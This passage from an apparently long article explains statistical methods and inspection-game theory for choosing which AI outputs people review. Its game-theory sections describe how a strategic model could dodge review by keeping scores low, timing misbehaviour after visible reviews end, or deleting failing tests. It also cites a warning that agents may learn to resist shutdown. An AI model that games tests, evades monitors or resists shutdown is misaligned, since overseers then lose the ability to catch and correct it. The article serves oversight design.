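Angelopoulos and colleagues call the correction in the third step the rectifier. Suppose the AI gives every high-score case a 30% probability of being bad, every middle-score case 2% and every low-score case 0.2%. The average score is then 0.66%, well above the true failure rate of 0.47%. On average, the sample will show that the scores are 0.19 percentage points too high, and subtracting this gives the correct rate.

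If *f* is the score, *y* the label, *n* the number of reviews and *N* the number of cases with scores, the 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N).

In the example, *N* is so large that the second term hardly matters. The interval is narrow if the scores predict individual labels well. A score that is too high by the same amount everywhere does not widen the interval, because subtracting a constant leaves the variance unchanged. With the scores above, 500 reviews give a standard error of 0.30 points. With correct scores for each stratum, it would be 0.29, the same as for proportional allocation, because both methods remove the variation between strata and leave the variation within them. This similarity is expected because PPI for an average is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

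Poor predictions can make PPI worse than ignoring the scores. If the AI simply predicts that every high-score case is bad and every other case is good, four out of five of its high-score predictions are wrong, and the standard error rises to 0.46 points. A tuned version, known as PPI++, fixes this by multiplying the scores by a number λ (lambda):

estimate = λ × (average score of all cases) + average of (y − λf) over the reviewed cases.

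Setting λ to 0 ignores the scores, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI evaluation, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as using the labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.20, which turns each flag into a 20% probability that the output is bad. This lowers the standard error from 0.46 to 0.29 points. In practice, the company would have to estimate λ from its labels, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

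### Reviewing uncertain cases more often

Ordinary PPI draws its human sample with equal chances. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead give a case a higher selection probability when the AI's prediction is more uncertain, then correct for this with Horvitz–Thompson weights:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [f + (y − f) × ξ/π].

The sum covers all *N* cases, and ξ is 1 for a reviewed case and 0 for any other. Every case contributes its score, and a reviewed case also contributes the score's error divided by the case's selection probability. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces this combination of weights and predictions back to 1976.

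Zrnic and Candès show that the most precise estimate comes from making π proportional to the typical size of the score's error, or more exactly to

√E[(y − f)²],

calculated separately for each kind of case. If *f* is the true rate in a case's stratum, this expression is the standard deviation of a label there, and the rule is the same as Neyman allocation. The gain from active inference is that it can give every case its own probability instead of using three broad groups.

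Nobody knows these errors in advance, so the company needs a proxy for them. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where *p* is the AI's probability that the answer is yes. This is a poor guide when failures are rare. In the example, it gives a low-score case 1/200 of the uncertainty of a high-score one, although the standard deviation of its label is about 1/13 as large. The rule would assign about 213, 191 and 96 reviews to the high, middle and low strata, and the standard error would be 0.31 points, no better than for a simple random sample.

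Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the uncertainty-based probabilities with equal ones, so that no case has a probability near zero. In the example, an even mix gives about 109, 118 and 273 reviews and a standard error of 0.21 points, close to the best possible. It also gives every case at least a 0.25% chance of review. This minimum, called a random floor, also helps against a strategic model that keeps its scores low.

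The company can also calculate which mix to use. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimate the squared error of the prediction for each case, divide it by the case's selection probability under a given mix, and add up the results. The best mix has the lowest total. The error estimates may be wrong, so Li and colleagues choose the mix with the lowest worst-case total, assuming the estimates are off by no more than a set amount.

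They show why this is needed with a survey about approval of a presidential candidate. When they trained the predictive model on a small dataset, sampling the uncertain respondents was less precise than sampling everyone equally, and the robust mix was better than either. Their theoretical guarantee applies to large samples and assumes that the error estimates become accurate, which a company could not count on with a dozen bad cases a week to learn from.

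A sequential version by Zrnic and Candès updates the predictions and selection probabilities as labels arrive, so the model can improve while reviews are under way. The estimate remains valid because each decision to review a case depends only on earlier labels. They found that this could make a model useful even when it started with very little training data.

### Dividing a budget between an AI rater and a human

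So far we have assumed that scores are free, but a careful AI judge that reads long transcripts can be expensive. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide a budget between a cheap "weak" rater and an expensive "strong" one, such as a human. Its method sets the total number of cases and the ratio of human labels to AI ratings, which earlier methods took as given.

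The weak rater rates every case in the evaluation, and the strong rater rates each one with probability π. The estimate has the same form as in active inference. Let *c* be the cost of a weak rating as a fraction of a strong one, *V* the variance of the strong ratings, and *M* the average squared difference between the two raters. If π must be the same for every case, the best value is

π = √(cM / (V − M)),

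provided that *M* is less than V/(1 + c). Otherwise the weak rater is too inaccurate to be worth using, and the strong rater should rate everything.

Suppose half of all answers are bad, so *V* is 0.25, and an AI rating costs 1% as much as a human review. If *M* is 0.05, people should review 5% of the cases, and the evaluation costs about 29% as much as an equally precise one that uses only people. If *M* is 0.15, people should review 12%, and the cost rises to about 70%.

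When π can vary between cases, the best policy depends on *u*, the expected squared difference between the raters for a given case:

π = γ√u if √u is at most τ, and π = 1 otherwise.

The strong rater therefore sees every case on which the weak rater is uncertain enough, and a sample of the rest. For a given threshold τ,

γ = min(√((c + P(u > τ²)) / (V − E[u; u ≤ τ²])), 1/τ).

P(u > τ²) is the share of cases above the threshold, and E[u; u ≤ τ²] is the average of *u* over all cases, counting those above the threshold as zero. If the denominator is zero or negative, γ is 1/τ. There is no formula for the best threshold, so Angelopoulos and colleagues try a range of values and keep the one with the lowest product of cost and error.

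Using the policy requires estimates of *V*, *M* and *u*. The researchers tested two ways of getting them: borrowing them from a related dataset, or having the strong rater label the first 200 cases. They used these datasets:

| Dataset | Quantity to estimate | Strong rater | Weak rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | How often GPT-4's answer beats Claude 2.1's | Majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts | Fine-tuned Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters |
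| Attributed QA | Share of answers that are correct and supported by the cited text | Human | T5 model with 11 billion parameters |
| ImageNet | Accuracy of an image classifier | Human | The classifier's own confidence |
| Seahorse | How often summaries are faithful to their source | Human | Fine-tuned mT5-XXL model |

They also made a version of the Chatbot Arena data that kept only the quarter of cases where the weak rater was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain. This gave the active policy more variation to use.

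The largest savings came from borrowing the estimates. The active policy needed about 40% of the budget that using the strong rater alone would have required to reduce the typical error in GPT-4's win rate to 5 percentage points. On the version with only easy and hard cases, it needed about 50%. The strong rater in both tests was another AI model, so these figures do not measure savings in human time.

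For the three datasets with human labels, the policy was estimated from the first 200 cases, and the gains varied. On Attributed QA, the active policy did only slightly better than a fixed rate, because the weak rater's reported uncertainty was similar for most cases. On ImageNet, both policies did much better than human labels alone, but they performed about equally well. A hypothetical policy based on the weak rater's true errors did much better, so the uncertainty estimates were limiting the active policy. On Seahorse, the weak rater was so inaccurate that even perfect knowledge of its errors would have helped only a little.

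Angelopoulos and colleagues also found in simulations that yes-or-no labels limit the benefit. Errors on such labels cannot be very large, and if the weak rater is accurate overall, its expected error varies little between cases. The running example is more promising, because *u* is about 160 times as high in the high-score stratum as in the low one. Even with free and correct scores, a fixed review rate would save at most 9% of the reviews that a simple random sample needs. The active policy could save about 57%, the same as Neyman allocation, but only if the company had good estimates of *u*.

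### Combining several AI raters

Companies often have several AI raters with different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the tuned version of PPI to this situation with a method called MultiPPI, which calculates how many cases to send to each combination of raters and how to weight the results. For example, a cheap rater might rate a huge number of cases, a better rater's ratings of fewer cases might be used to correct the cheap rater's, and human labels might be used to correct the better rater's.

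The best plan depends on the covariance matrix of the raters' verdicts, which describes how the verdicts vary together. If the company knows this matrix, no other method with the same budget has a lower worst-case squared error. In practice, the company estimates the matrix from cases that every rater has labelled.

The researchers started each of three experiments with 250 such cases and bought additional AI ratings. The experiments estimated a chatbot's win rate, the share of mathematical solutions that were correct, and the factual accuracy of AI-written biographies of 524 computer scientists. MultiPPI had lower error than every alternative at all budgets they tested. It relied mainly on cheap raters when the budget was small and added expensive ones as the budget grew.

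A more expensive rater was not always worth the extra cost. In the chatbot experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts tracked human preferences no better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so Pro was never the best choice as the only AI rater. In the mathematics experiment, letting the AI reason for longer made its verdicts track the right answers more closely but left a systematic bias, which the correction from labelled cases removed.

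MultiPPI helps a company get more from the human labels it already has, but it doesn't choose which cases people should review. It sets the number of cases for each combination of raters without considering how difficult each case is. Cowen-Breen and colleagues also use the 250 labelled cases twice, once to plan the ratings and once to make the estimate. This introduces a small bias, and in the biography experiment the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time at large budgets.

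### Measuring finds few bad cases

Staff find about 12 bad transcripts a week with the Neyman sample, compared with about 100 if they do all 500 reviews in the high-score stratum. The Neyman sample includes a bad low-score transcript only about once every three weeks, although the low-score stratum contains 90 of them each week. If catching a bad case prevents serious harm, the extra precision may not justify missing 88 more bad cases a week.

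A company can choose something in between, because the estimate is unbiased for any positive selection probabilities. Suppose that it draws 250 transcripts at random from the high-score stratum and divides the other 250 reviews between the middle and low strata by Neyman's formula:

| Allocation | High | Middle | Low | Standard error (percentage points) | Bad cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
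| Proportional | 5 | 45 | 450 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Neyman | 44 | 140 | 316 | 0.20 | 12 |
| Half in the high-score stratum | 250 | 77 | 173 | 0.26 | 52 |
| All in the high-score stratum | 500 | 0 | 0 | No estimate for all cases | 100 |

Putting half the reviews in the high-score stratum finds more than 20 times as many bad cases as proportional allocation and measures the failure rate more precisely. But staff have to draw the 250 cases at random from that stratum. If they take the 250 highest scores instead, the stratum's other 750 cases have no chance of review, and the sample no longer gives an unbiased estimate.

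## Choosing review probabilities against an opponent

The selection rules so far treat the bad cases as fixed. In the running example, 90 low-score transcripts are bad however the company uses its 500 reviews. But a strategic model, or a person misusing a model, may learn which cases people review and misbehave in the others. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is keeping rules that it would gain by breaking. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s. Its other applications include tax audits and fare evasion.

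Neither side can settle on a predictable choice. If the inspector always checks a case, the opponent behaves well there, so the inspector would rather save the effort. But once the inspector stops checking, the opponent misbehaves, and the inspector wants to check again. The inspector can avoid this cycle by choosing at random which cases to check, with probabilities that leave no case where the opponent can safely misbehave.

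### Equalising the opponent's payoff

In the simplest version, the game is zero-sum: the opponent gains whatever the company loses. Suppose an AI agent's work falls into two classes with equal numbers of cases. Undetected misbehaviour does the company 10 units of harm in class A, where the agent edits live code, and 2 in class B, where it drafts internal documents. A review always detects misbehaviour in time to prevent the harm. The company has enough capacity to review 90% of one class and can split those reviews between the two, so the two review probabilities add up to 0.9. The opponent knows both probabilities, but not which cases the company will review, and misbehaves in the class where the expected harm is greater.

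| Policy | Review probability in A | Review probability in B | Expected harm in A | Expected harm in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 45% | 45% | 5.50 | 1.10 |
| In proportion to harm | 75% | 15% | 2.50 | 1.70 |
| Everything on A | 90% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Equalising | 82% | 8% | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The company suffers the larger of the two harms in each row. To make that as small as possible, it sets them equal:

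10(1 − p_A) = 2(1 − p_B), with p_A + p_B = 0.9.

The solution is p_A ≈ 0.82 and p_B ≈ 0.08, and the expected harm is 1.83 in either class. If the company moved reviews from one class to the other, the expected harm would rise in the class that lost them, and the opponent would choose that class.

If the company's budget were too small to review 80% of class A, it should use every review on A, because misbehaviour there would still do more expected harm than the 2 it does in an unreviewed class B. Once the company can review 80% of A, five of every six extra reviews should go to B to keep expected harm equal in the two classes, because each review reduces expected harm in B by only a fifth as much as in A.

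In this example, putting all the reviews on class A is only slightly worse than equalising. Choosing predictably which outputs to review within a class is far worse. If the company always reviewed the 90% of class A with the highest scores, an opponent who could keep an output's score low would misbehave in the other 10% and cause the full harm of 10.

The opponent's equilibrium strategy is to misbehave in class A one time in six and in class B otherwise. The company then gains nothing by moving reviews between the classes. About two-thirds of the misbehaviour that reviewers catch will come from class A, although five-sixths of all misbehaviour is in class B. A company that moved its reviews to wherever it had caught the most would therefore move them towards class A, which is the wrong direction.

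Reviewers' mistakes also change the best split. If reviewers catch only 70% of the misbehaviour they review, the company should put the whole budget on class A, and the expected harm doubles to 3.7.

Scores are no longer useful if an opponent has full control over them. If bad transcripts in the running example were equally harmful in every stratum, the equalising policy would give each of the 100,000 transcripts the same 0.5% chance of review. In practice, an opponent may have to give up some of its aims to keep a score low, and the scores then remain partly useful.

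### How large a penalty must be

In the zero-sum game, the opponent always misbehaves, because getting caught is no worse than never having tried. Deterrence requires a penalty. Let *g* be the gain from undetected misbehaviour, *p* the chance of review, and *F* everything the opponent loses if a reviewer catches it, including the gain itself. On average, misbehaving yields g − pF and behaving well yields nothing, so the opponent behaves well if

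pF > g.

If detection only cancels the gain, *F* equals *g*, and even a 99% chance of review does not deter.

At a review probability of 0.5%, the penalty must be more than 200 times the gain. Under the Neyman allocation described earlier, it must be 23 times the gain in the high-score stratum, 64 times in the middle one and 285 times in the low one. These multiples equal the number of cases each review represents, because both are 1/p. If reviewers catch only 70% of the misbehaviour they see, the required penalty in the low-score stratum rises to about 407 times the gain.

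*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes an audit scheduler for personal AI agents. The scheduler selects the combination of checks that is most likely to expose a false claim and fits within a budget. If three checks each catch half of false claims and miss the rest independently, together they catch 87.5%. The scheduler also chooses at random which claims to check, because an agent that can predict audits can avoid them.

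The gain from cheating depends on what the opponent would otherwise do. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models applicants, for a loan for example, who can either improve their qualifications or fake them. In one example, earning a credential costs 0.6, inflating income costs 0.3 and exaggerating assets costs 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so an applicant who is caught loses 2. With an audit probability of 5%, exaggerating assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant cheats. At 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. Exaggerating assets saves 0.4 compared with honest effort, so an audit probability of 0.4 / 2 = 20% is enough to deter it.

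A coding agent that deletes a failing test similarly gains whatever it saves by not fixing the code. If the company lets the agent report that it could not finish, and penalizes this less than a failure, the agent gains less by cheating and a lower review probability may be enough to deter it.

Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a 20% chance of losing 2 deters as well as a 2% chance of losing 20. The choice between them still matters because audits sometimes wrongly accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that does not bear that harm prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts it prefers mild penalties and more detection. Overall welfare is highest when audits are just strict enough to deter cheating.

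They also show that when applicants differ in what they stand to lose, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them from cheating. Some remaining misbehaviour therefore does not mean the policy has failed. Finding the best allocation can be computationally hard if people can cheat in overlapping ways and the number of inspections is capped, but it is manageable when there are only a few kinds of cheating to audit.

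### Publishing the policy

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and responds. A company could commit first by publishing its review probabilities while keeping secret which cases it will review.

Suppose a review costs the company 1, undetected misbehaviour costs it 10, and misbehaviour that a reviewer catches costs it 3, including the cost of the review. The opponent gains 1 from misbehaving and receives a penalty of 5 if caught.

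| | Opponent behaves well | Opponent misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | Company −1, opponent 0 | Company −3, opponent −4 |
| Company does not review | Company 0, opponent 0 | Company −10, opponent +1 |

Without commitment, in equilibrium the company reviews 20% of cases and the opponent misbehaves in 12.5% of all cases. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the company loses 1.25 per case on average. If the company instead commits to reviewing slightly more than 20%, the opponent does better by behaving well, and the company's only loss is from reviewing, about 0.2 per case. Von Stengel proves that, in such games generally, the inspector commits to essentially the same review probability as it would use without commitment, but the opponent stops misbehaving.

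Commitment also changes the effect of larger penalties. If the penalty rises from 5 to 10, a committed company can halve its reviews and still deter misbehavior. Without commitment, the company also halves its reviews, but the opponent still misbehaves in 12.5% of cases, because that rate depends only on the company's costs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an AI "solver" and an AI "auditor" that learn together. When penalties make the solver behave well, the auditor has less reason to check its work.

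A company will also be tempted to spend its review money elsewhere once its policy works, because reviewers will find almost nothing. To remain credible, it needs a way to show that it still reviews at the published rate, for instance by letting an outside evaluator check its records of the random draws.

An opponent may not be able to observe the policy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies when this matters. If the game is zero-sum, the 82% and 8% split is best whether or not the company publishes it. In other games, the side that commits can do at least as well as in any equilibrium without commitment. The paper considers a defender who covers some targets and an attacker who picks one. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the best policy to announce is also an equilibrium policy when the attacker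 can't observe it. The defender can then use it without knowing what the attacker has seen.

That result can fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once. This could matter for AI, because a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model at the same time.

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using these security games to divide scarce reviewers between areas such as coding, medicine and law. The opponent can be a human attacker or the worst failure that could occur, so the model need not have any goals. They consider it conservative to assume that the opponent sees the policy, since a policy that works under that assumption should also work when the opponent knows less. Airport police, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used such games to plan patrols. But Kim and colleagues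 report no experiments with AI review, and they list estimating the harm from rare, severe failures as an unsolved problem. The review probabilities can't be calculated without those estimates.

Timing also matters if the opponent can count the reviews as they happen. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer series of periods, and once they run out, the opponent can misbehave safely. Suppose there is one inspection in five days. If getting caught ends the game without further penalty, the inspection should have a 20% chance of falling on each day. If the penalty is four times the gain from misbehaving, the chance should be 11% on each of the first four days and 56% on the last. An opponent who fears the penalty waits until the inspection is over, so the inspector should usually save it for the last day. Similarly, if a company visibly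 finishes its weekly reviews by Thursday, an opponent can misbehave safely on Friday.

If the penalty for a violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained, von Stengel's formula for the inspection probability depends only on that proportion and on how many inspections and periods remain. The inspector therefore does not need to know how much misbehaviour has already gone undetected. This is useful for AI review because the company has no record of what its reviewers missed.

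### Auditing many agents by what they report

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a larger game, in which many agents each report a type and receive a payment that depends on the report. Its example is a welfare programme where applicants state their assets. A comparable case in AI would be agents that label their own work as "finished" or "unfinished" and receive a higher reward for "finished".

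The principal, who runs the programme, commits to auditing reports of type *k* with probability p_k. An audit always exposes a false report, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. An agent who falsely reports type *k* therefore expects

pay(k) − p_k × pen(k).

Suppose there are two equally common types of agent. The low type receives 1 and the high type 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming to be high is 4. If the audit probability is p, a low-type agent gets 1 by being honest and 2 − 4p by lying, so honesty is better when p is above 25%. At exactly 25%, the agent is indifferent, and the principal's result in Das and colleagues' example is 1.875 if everyone is honest and 0.25 if every low-type agent lies.

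When a policy has several equilibria, Das and colleagues judge it by the one that is worst for the principal. A policy of exactly 25% therefore scores 0.25, while one slightly above 25% scores almost 1.875. No probability is best, because the principal could always improve its score by moving closer to 25% from above, but it can get as close to 1.875 as it likes.

With more types, agents whose honest payment is below the best payoff from lying will lie, and those above it will be honest. If *u* is the payoff that the principal leaves for lying, the audit probability that produces it is

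p_k = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k).

Reports whose payment is below *u* need no audits. If the payment and the penalty are both 10 for class A and both 2 for class B, and *u* is 1.83, the audit probabilities are 82% for class A and 8% for class B, as in the earlier example.

The best policy makes the false reports almost equally attractive. If deterring everyone is too expensive, the principal makes one false report slightly more attractive than the others, so that all the liars choose it. The algorithm compares every combination of the lowest type that stays honest and the report that liars choose. Sometimes the best policy lets low types lie, because auditing enough to stop them would cost more than the lies do.

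Das and colleagues also consider a fixed audit budget, with policies that depend on the reports. In the example with two types, suppose the principal can audit 20% of all agents. If everyone is honest, only half of them claim the high type, so the principal can audit 40% of those claims, and low-type agents do better by being honest. But if everyone claims the high type, the same budget covers only 20% of claims, and low-type agents do better by lying. Both situations are stable. The principal can rule out the second only with a budget above 25% of all agents. Below that, the policy that does best in the worst case spends all the audits on the highest report.

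The same thing could happen with AI outputs. A review budget that deters misbehaviour when it is rare could stop deterring it if many agents started misbehaving at once, because each suspicious case would then be less likely to be reviewed.

Das and colleagues give a simpler rule for a principal who only wants to minimise the largest gain from lying. The principal starts with the report that offers the largest gain and raises its audit probability until that gain falls to the level of the next largest. It then raises the audit probabilities of both reports together until the budget runs out.

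When each audit has a cost but there is no overall budget, a policy that responds to the reports does no better than a fixed one if two conditions hold. First, a higher report must not raise the penalty by a larger proportion than it raises the payment. A penalty equal to the payment plus a fixed fine meets this condition. Second, each agent must be so small that its own report does not affect anyone's chance of being audited. Agents then respond only to the audit probabilities they end up facing, so whatever behaviour a responsive policy produces, some fixed policy can produce too.

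The second condition may fail for AI review. If one model produced all 100,000 transcripts in the running example, a change in its behaviour would change the whole distribution. The model would also face the same reviewers next week. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) analyses a repeated game in which a provider of AI computation has a deposit at stake. In this game, auditing more often after suspicious signals can deter cheating even when the deposit is too small for any constant audit rate to do so. While the provider is honest, suspicion fades and the principal audits only at a low baseline rate.

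### What counts as a penalty for a model

People who misuse a model can lose their accounts or face prosecution. Possible penalties for a model itself are a lower reward in training, retraining after deployment, withdrawal from service and the loss of permissions.

A penalty in training can work even if the model doesn't think about being caught. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues use "incentive" only in the sense that training makes a behaviour more likely. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 for a cheat that fools an automatic test, where honest work would have earned nothing. If people review 0.5% of its outputs and training subtracts *F* when they catch a cheat, cheating earns 1 − 0.005*F* on average. The deterrence condition therefore still requires a penalty of more than 200, even if the model knows nothing about the review rate. But the signal is very noisy, because a penalty of 200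 averages 1 per cheat with a standard deviation of about 14. Training may therefore need a great many cheats before the penalty has a reliable effect.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues tested training penalties with a small coding model, the solver, that could write a solution or abstain, while an auditor model tried to expose bugs. A controller kept adjusting the rewards for both. The solver's wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% of problems, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. On a separate benchmark, the solver also gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a simple fixed reward, but it solved fewer problems because it abstained more often. The researchers ran each method only once. The result shows that penalties can shape a model during training, which is different from a deployed model taking a penalty into account before it acts.

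Retraining and withdrawal come after the misbehaviour, so they can deter a deployed model only if its choices depend on what will later happen to it or its successors. Losing permissions is a more immediate penalty, because it changes what an agent can do in its next task. Su describes five levels of authority, from reading files to spending money, and an agent moves down after a verified incident. Su considers an incentive real only if the company can set it, the agent can observe it before acting, it depends on verified results, and it changes what the agent can do or what it receives.

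Merely telling a model about a penalty may do little. In an experiment with 60 tasks, Su told models that their bonus and continued employment depended on success. In the setting where there was room for improvement, the success rate was 86.7% with this message and 90.0% without it, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.62). This is weak evidence about deterrence because only 15 of the tasks were hard enough to show an effect, the models almost never made false claims, and the message threatened a penalty for poor performance rather than for misbehaviour. Other researchers have tested more directly whether models act on expected review.

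Penalties that do work could create another risk. Su warns that if continued operation is valuable to a capable agent, the agent may learn to protect it, for example by resisting a shutdown. A company that relied on threatening to withdraw an agent would strengthen that motive.

If penalties do not affect a model's choices, no published review rate will deter misbehaviour, so the company loses the benefit of commitment in the game with penalties. The equalising policy still works, because it relies only on reviewers catching misbehaviour before it does harm. In the two-class example, it limits the expected harm of each attempt to 1.83, regardless of the model's information or objective. This guarantee does not hold for reviews that come too late to prevent the harm.

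Equalising protects the company against an opponent but leaves more harm when there is none. If bad cases arise by accident and are equally common in both classes, the company should put the whole budget on class A, which lowers the average harm of a bad case to 1.5. Equalising would leave it at 1.83.

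## How many reviews does careful selection save?

If bad cases are accidental rather than deliberate, a company can choose whichever sample measures the failure rate most precisely. In the running example, Neyman allocation needs 57% fewer reviews than a simple random sample of the same precision. But to calculate that allocation, the company must already know the rate of bad cases in each stratum. The savings are usually smaller with real scores and human verdicts.

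Researchers mostly measure the savings with replay experiments. They take a dataset in which every case already has a label, hide the labels, and use a selection rule to choose which ones to reveal. The rule can use the scores of all cases but only the labels already revealed. They then compare the estimate with the true average of the whole dataset. They repeat this with new random draws, often thousands of times, and average the squared differences to get the mean squared error. When the sample is a small part of the pool, this error is inversely proportional to the number of reviews, so a method that cuts it by 5% needs about 5% fewer reviews to reach the same error.

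A replay treats the stored labels as correct and usually assigns the same effort to each one, although some transcripts take far longer to read than others. It doesn't account for reviewers getting tired or the model under review changing its behaviour. Most of the datasets also record common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer, so they are a poor guide to failures that occur once in a thousand cases.

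### Strata leave little for a correction to add

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough comparison. Three of its four datasets contain human preferences between pairs of answers: 648 pairs from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 from Chatbot Arena and 2,017 from HelpSteer3. The fourth, AttributedQA, records whether the cited evidence supports each of 1,000 answers from 19 question-answering systems. Two AI judges scored the preference pairs, which gave eight combinations of judge and quantity to estimate. The main experiments revealed a quarter of the labels.

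Liu, Zou and colleagues applied different calculations to the same labels, then kept the calculation fixed and changed how many labels came from each stratum. Their deliberately simple reference method sorts the cases by score into ten strata, reviews the same share of each, and averages the labels, weighted by stratum size.

This plain method captured most of the benefit available from the scores. Without score strata, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one question-answering system. The researchers then added a score-based correction, as in prediction-powered inference (PPI). To find the most that a fixed linear correction could achieve, they calculated the best one for each stratum from all the hidden labels, which would be impossible in practice. It reduced the squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. When they estimated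 the correction from the sampled labels instead, the error rose slightly in all eight preference combinations.

This is because strata and corrections both remove the variation between cases with different scores, as in the running example, so a correction has little left to adjust in a stratified sample. Without score strata, corrections cut the error by 4% to 38%.

Using more strata can make an estimate less precise. HelpSteer3 has four kinds of task, so dividing each into ten score strata makes 40 strata. With a budget of 100 labels, 30 of those strata received only two labels each, and using five strata per task gave a more precise estimate.

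The result about corrections probably carries over to safety review, but the success of equal review rates may not. Differences between score strata accounted for as much as 38% of the variance of the preference labels, and sampling every stratum at the same rate removes that variance. In the running example, these differences account for only 9%. When failures are rare, most of the possible saving comes from reviewing some strata more heavily than others, and Liu, Zou and colleagues found both the largest gains and the largest failures with such unequal rates.

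### Scores that are too confident

Neyman's formula needs the standard deviation of the human labels in each stratum. Liu, Zou and colleagues estimated it from the AI scores, since a score of 50% implies mixed verdicts and a score of 99% implies that nearly all the verdicts will be the same.

This split lowered the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but its effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, people had given the same verdict to every answer within each of the five lowest-scoring strata, so the rule could move labels out of those strata without adding error. In the worst case, answers in the highest-scoring stratum had scores close to 1, but people judged only 77% of them to be supported. The rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5. Since the stratum contained about 100 answers, its contribution to the squared error rose more than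 sixfold.

Careful selection depends on how well a judge's scores show where human verdicts vary, and a judge that is accurate overall can still get this wrong. Making the judges' probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 configurations, while making them less extreme lowered it in 20. A company should therefore sample at closer to equal rates than very confident scores suggest.

### The cost of a pilot

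A company can also measure the variation directly by labelling a pilot sample before deciding where to spend the rest of its budget. Liu, Zou and colleagues spent about a fifth of the budget on the pilot. The pilot labels count towards the final estimate, but combining them with the later labels can bias it.

Suppose that 5% of the cases in a stratum are bad and the pilot samples ten cases from it. If all ten are good, the company concludes that the stratum is uniform, stops reviewing, and estimates that no cases are bad. If any are bad, it reviews another 90 cases and averages all 100 labels. The pilot contains no bad cases about 60% of the time, so the average estimate is only 2.3%. The estimate is too low on average because the company reviews more cases when the pilot's bad rate is too high, which dilutes the error, but not when it is too low.

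Even with this bias, a split based on the pilot gave a lower squared error than the plain method for 14 of the 19 question-answering systems. But a split based only on the scores, which needs no pilot, did better for all 19. On the preference data, the pilot-based split never clearly beat the plain method and raised the error by as much as 60%.

Averaging the two splits gave lower error than the score-based split for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of about 7%, but for only one of the eight preference combinations. One method that weights the labels to avoid the bias raised the error by 19% even when the pilot had no influence on the split.

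### Margins of error and rankings

The mixture's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Bias was only part of the problem, since intervals from an unbiased way of combining the pilot-based labels contained the true value just 85% to 93% of the time. The estimated variance was correct on average, but its median was 55% to 75% of the true variance, because a few very large estimates offset many small ones. A company would therefore usually report too narrow a margin of error.

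More precise estimates can also lead to worse choices between systems. With 250 labels per system, the score-based split that improved the estimates for 13 of 19 systems picked the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for equal rates. With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1%. When reviewers judge two systems on the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both estimates, so much of the error cancels out in the difference between them. Changing the split can reduce this cancellation and make the estimates for the leading systems less precise.

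How results are combined can matter as much as which cases are chosen. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking agents from as few results as possible. Ranking by average score was among the best methods on synthetic data but the worst of 16 on Atari game results. Most of the methods chose tasks and agents at random in the same way and differed only in how they turned the results into a ranking.

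### More favourable results and their baselines

Other studies report considerably larger savings. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to decide which of a larger model's answers to check. The small model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five strata by how much the meaning of those answers varies. It then reviews a larger share of the questions in strata with more variation. On one benchmark, 144 labels chosen this way gave the same precision as 200 random ones. Savings on four benchmarks ranged from 15% to 28% and averaged 22.9%.

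The rule is a cautious version of Neyman's. It adds 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum's review rate is more than about 1.7 times another's. This limits the damage when a confident estimate is wrong, as in the case where a stratum's labels were cut from 25 to 5. However, the labels were answer keys to exam-style questions, and answer keys are more consistent than human judgments of an agent's behavior.

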